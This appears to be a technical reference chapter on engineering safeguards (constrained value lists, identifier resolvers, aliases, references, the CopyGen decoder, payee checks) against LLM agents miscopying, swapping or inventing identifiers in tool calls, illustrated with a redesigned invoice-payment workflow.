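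If the right value isn't on the list, the model has to choose a wrong one, so an invoice from a new supplier would lead to a payment to an existing supplier. Without the list, the model might have invented an IBAN, which the bank would probably have rejected. The list therefore needs a "none of these" entry, and code must stop the payment when the model chooses it.

### Correct text in a broken call

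Some tool calls fail even though the model copied everything correctly. *Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in Pi, a harness for coding agents. Pi's editing tool takes a list of changes, each with the old text and its replacement. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added fields that the tool doesn't have, such as "requireUnique" or "oldText2", and Pi rejected the calls. In the rejected calls that Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were correct to the last byte.

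Older Claude models didn't show this fault. Ronacher couldn't reproduce it with a single fresh request, but when he continued one user's long session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the rate. Strict mode, a setting that makes the model's output follow the tool's definition, eliminated the fault in his runs.

Ronacher's best guess is that the newer models were trained with Claude Code or something like it. Claude Code silently drops fields it doesn't recognise, so training with it would have done little to stop a model from adding them.

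To measure how well Opus 4.8 copies in such a session, a firm would have to compare the values inside the calls with their sources. If it only counted rejected calls, it might wrongly conclude that the model copies badly. Strict mode controls which fields a call contains, but a field that accepts any text also accepts a wrong account number.

Combining strict mode with a list of valid values would fix this, but a very long list may exceed Anthropic's limit on how complex a tool definition can be in strict mode, and the request would then fail. A firm with thousands of suppliers might have to narrow the list first, for example to those with open orders.

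### Rejecting identifiers that aren't on file

Code can also check an identifier after the model writes it, by looking it up in a register of real ones. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) studies this kind of check for tool names and arguments. Iyer gave ten models prompts designed to provoke bad calls, and they produced 322 in 1,200 attempts. The models invented a tool 34 times when they wrote calls as plain JSON text, and three times when the provider enforced the tool definitions.

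Iyer's resolver, the program that does the lookup, rejects a call if the tool isn't in the register or the arguments don't fit it, but it accepts a valid call to the wrong tool. Iyer tested this with 400 scripted calls that used one tool's name with another tool's arguments, and the resolver accepted 61 because the arguments happened to fit. A resolver for account numbers would likewise accept the Irish supplier's number by mistake, since that number is in the register too.

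The resolver should not try to repair a bad identifier. Iyer also tested a lenient version that accepted any name within one character of a real one, and it let through about a third of the invented tool names. With account numbers, the agent might write 98765431 when the register contains both 98765432 and 98765421. Both differ from the agent's number by one digit, so a lenient resolver would have no basis for choosing between them.

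Ordinary software sometimes makes such repairs without the developer's knowledge. Tarkhanov's *Making Rails Global IDs safer* describes an agent for an invoicing program written in Ruby on Rails, a web framework. Each invoice had a short number and a UUID, and the model once put the UUID where the number belonged. Rails took the digits at the start of the UUID as the invoice number and ignored the rest. For example, an ID that begins "22ecb3fd" returns invoice 22, which is the wrong invoice and might belong to a different user.

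Tarkhanov recommends rejecting any invoice number that contains anything except digits, and searching only the current user's records. The program can also issue signed IDs, which include a code computed with a secret key. A model can't make up a valid code, and a miscopied ID fails the program's check. But Tarkhanov's example of a signed ID has 174 characters, so the model has far more to copy.

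A resolver can accept any identifier that appeared in the agent's input, or only those the firm already trusts. In the first case, code looks for the account number on the invoice, as in the earlier check for new suppliers, and in tool results from the same task. A fraudster's number passes this check because it is printed on the forged invoice.

The resolver must search the complete results rather than a shortened version. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) points out that a checker may see only part of an agent's history, so the text that determines the correct value can be missing. A resolver without that text would reject a correct number.

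*Agent-Sentry* (2026) takes the second approach. It builds a list of recipients, accounts and similar values from earlier runs in which nothing went wrong, leaving out free text such as message bodies, which changes every time. A new account number would fail this test whether it came from a forged invoice or an honest new supplier's first invoice, so a person has to approve new entries.

Each entry in the *Agent-Sentry* list records a tool, an argument and a value. For payments, each entry would also have to record which supplier the account belongs to.

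### Passing a value without writing it

Sometimes a tool can get the identifier without the model. In an example from the software vendor Wonderful's documentation, a tool that changes a user's email address takes only the new address from the model and gets the user's ID from the logged-in session, so the agent can't change the wrong user's address. This works only when the login narrows the choice to one record. It doesn't work for a payment agent that has to choose among many suppliers.

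The model can also write a reference to a value instead of the value itself. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, let a model make several calls at once, with later calls referring to the results of earlier ones. In a notation like theirs, a payment might look like this:

```
call 0: find_supplier(name="Harbour Print Ltd")
call 1: create_payment(account="$0.suppliers[0].iban")
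```

The program runs the first call, takes the IBAN from the result and puts it into the second call, so the model writes a path to the IBAN instead of its digits.

Small models may need training to use references. Qwen3-4B never used them in these tests, even though the prompt said it could. After training on examples, it completed 99.4% of similar office tasks in this mode, such as scheduling meetings and sending emails.

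A reference can still point to the wrong record. In the payment above, the model wrote "suppliers[0]", meaning the first match, before it had seen any results. If two suppliers are called Harbour Print Ltd, the money may go to the wrong one, as in Zhao and colleagues' retail test. The tool could prevent this by returning an error whenever it finds more than one match.

A reference can also point to the wrong field. In an example from *From State to Action* (2026), a user chooses a museum from a list and asks for details. Two trained versions of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, find the right museum and the right tool, but both give the tool "museum_001" instead of the Wikidata ID it needs, Q123456. A payment agent could similarly pass a supplier's internal ID where the bank expects an IBAN.

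The agent can avoid copying identifiers by passing the whole supplier record and letting each tool take the field it needs. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a system that would allow this, because its agents work directly on objects in the program's memory. According to the paper, most agent frameworks copy values as text whenever the values move between parts of the system.

An agent can also write a short program that calls the tools and passes data between them in variables. Anthropic recommended this approach in 2025, partly because models may make mistakes when they copy large documents or complex data from one call to the next. Anthropic also described a harness that replaces personal data with placeholders before the data reaches the model, then looks up the real values when another tool needs them. These placeholders are aliases that the developer doesn't have to manage by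 hand.

The firm then needs a secure place to run the agent's programs, with limits on what they can do. An agent that can see an account number could type it into its program, so the harness should show the agent a placeholder instead.

### A decoder that does the copying

Aliases and references don't help when the model has to reproduce the text itself, for example to quote a contract clause. Zhang and colleagues built CopyGen for this purpose. It adds three small trained networks to a frozen model, meaning one whose own parameters stay fixed, and they control the copying:

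1. When to copy. CopyGen measures how many of the latest tokens also appear in a row in the source. If the run is long enough, the first network decides whether to start copying.
2. How far to copy. The second network proposes a number of source tokens to add.
3. When to stop. The model scores the proposed tokens one at a time, and the third network adjusts the source margin of each. CopyGen keeps the tokens up to the first one whose adjusted margin is zero or less.

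With Qwen3-8B on scientific passages, the median proposal was 197 tokens long, and CopyGen kept a median of 140 tokens. Across three small models and four tasks, CopyGen raised average exact match from 51.9% to 70.3%.

| Method | Random keys | Code | Scientific passages | Contract clauses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 54.5% | 76.9% | 62.3% | 13.7% | 51.9% |
| Allow only tokens that continue the source | 54.5% | 89.4% | 62.5% | 0% | 51.6% |
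| Always copy the longest match | 0% | 92.9% | 12.4% | 0% | 26.3% |
| CopyGen | 88.4% | 82.7% | 86.4% | 23.6% | 70.3% |

*Exact match averaged over Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B, from Zhang and colleagues.*

The two simpler rules did better than CopyGen on code but brought no gain on average. Zhang and colleagues say such rules can't reliably detect where the requested text starts and stops. The first rule failed on every contract item, where the model had to put the clauses inside JSON strings. Tool calls usually have the same format, so a rule that permits only source text could break them too.

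CopyGen was also about 15 times as fast as the model alone, because it adds many tokens at once. Training the models on the tasks raised the average much further, to 91.3%, and adding CopyGen brought it to 95.2%. CopyGen helped some trained models a lot with random keys, raising the share that Qwen3-4B copied correctly from 56.0% to 90.4%.

The method needs every token's score and the model's internal state, so a firm can't add it to a commercial model it uses over the internet. It also needs suitable training examples. When the researchers trained it only on code and scientific passages, it did not improve Qwen3-8B's performance on contracts.

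CopyGen can't prevent a swap, because it starts only after the model has written a few tokens that match the source. By then the model may already have chosen the wrong supplier.

### The invoice payment, redesigned

These methods work together. The payment from the start of this reference could run as follows:

1. Code reads the invoice, stores any IBAN it finds and shows the model a placeholder instead.
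2. Code gives the model a list of open purchase orders, each with an alias, the supplier's name and town, and a description of the goods. The last entry is "none of these".
3. The model decides which order the invoice belongs to and writes one call, such as pay(order="harbour-print-k9w4"). Constrained decoding limits it to the entries on the list. If it chooses "none of these", the invoice goes to a person.
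4. Code looks up the supplier's IBAN in the supplier file and the amount in the purchase order. If the invoice shows a different IBAN or amount, code holds the payment.
5. Code sends the IBAN and the supplier's name to the bank, runs the payee check and compares the number the bank has stored with the one on file. If everything agrees, it releases the payment.

The model writes no part of the IBAN or the amount. If the invoice says only "our usual account", code uses the IBAN on file and the model has nothing to invent. If a fraudster has put a different IBAN on the invoice, step 4 stops the payment.

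The model still has to match each invoice to an order. In the earlier example of 1,000 invoices, this design would remove the one expected miscopy and the four invented numbers, but the model might still choose the wrong supplier in the five cases where two had the same name. Step 4 would catch these errors if the invoice showed an IBAN, because the supplier the model chose would have a different one on file. If the invoice showed no IBAN and two orders were for the same amount, the money would go to the namesake, and the payee check would report a match.

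The table compares the safeguards one by one. Most of them do nothing about swaps.

| Safeguard | Miscopy | Swap | Fabrication | Forged source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | Prevents it, but a wrong alias can cause a swap | No | Code rejects unknown aliases | Only if the alias stands for a record on file |
| List of valid values | Prevents it | No | Prevents it, but can force a swap | Only if the list comes from the supplier file |
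| Lookup in the invoice and earlier results | Catches nearly all | No | Catches nearly all | No |
| Lookup of the supplier's own account on file | Catches it | Only if the agent names the right supplier | Catches it | Catches a changed account |
| Reference to a stored value | Prevents it | No | Prevents it | No |
| CopyGen | Reduces it | No | No | No |
| Check digits | Catch most | No | Catch most | No |
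| Payee check with the name from the supplier file | Catches nearly all | Only if the agent names the right supplier and the names differ | Catches nearly all | Catches most |

*What each safeguard does on its own, assuming that the supplier file is correct and the agent can't change it.*
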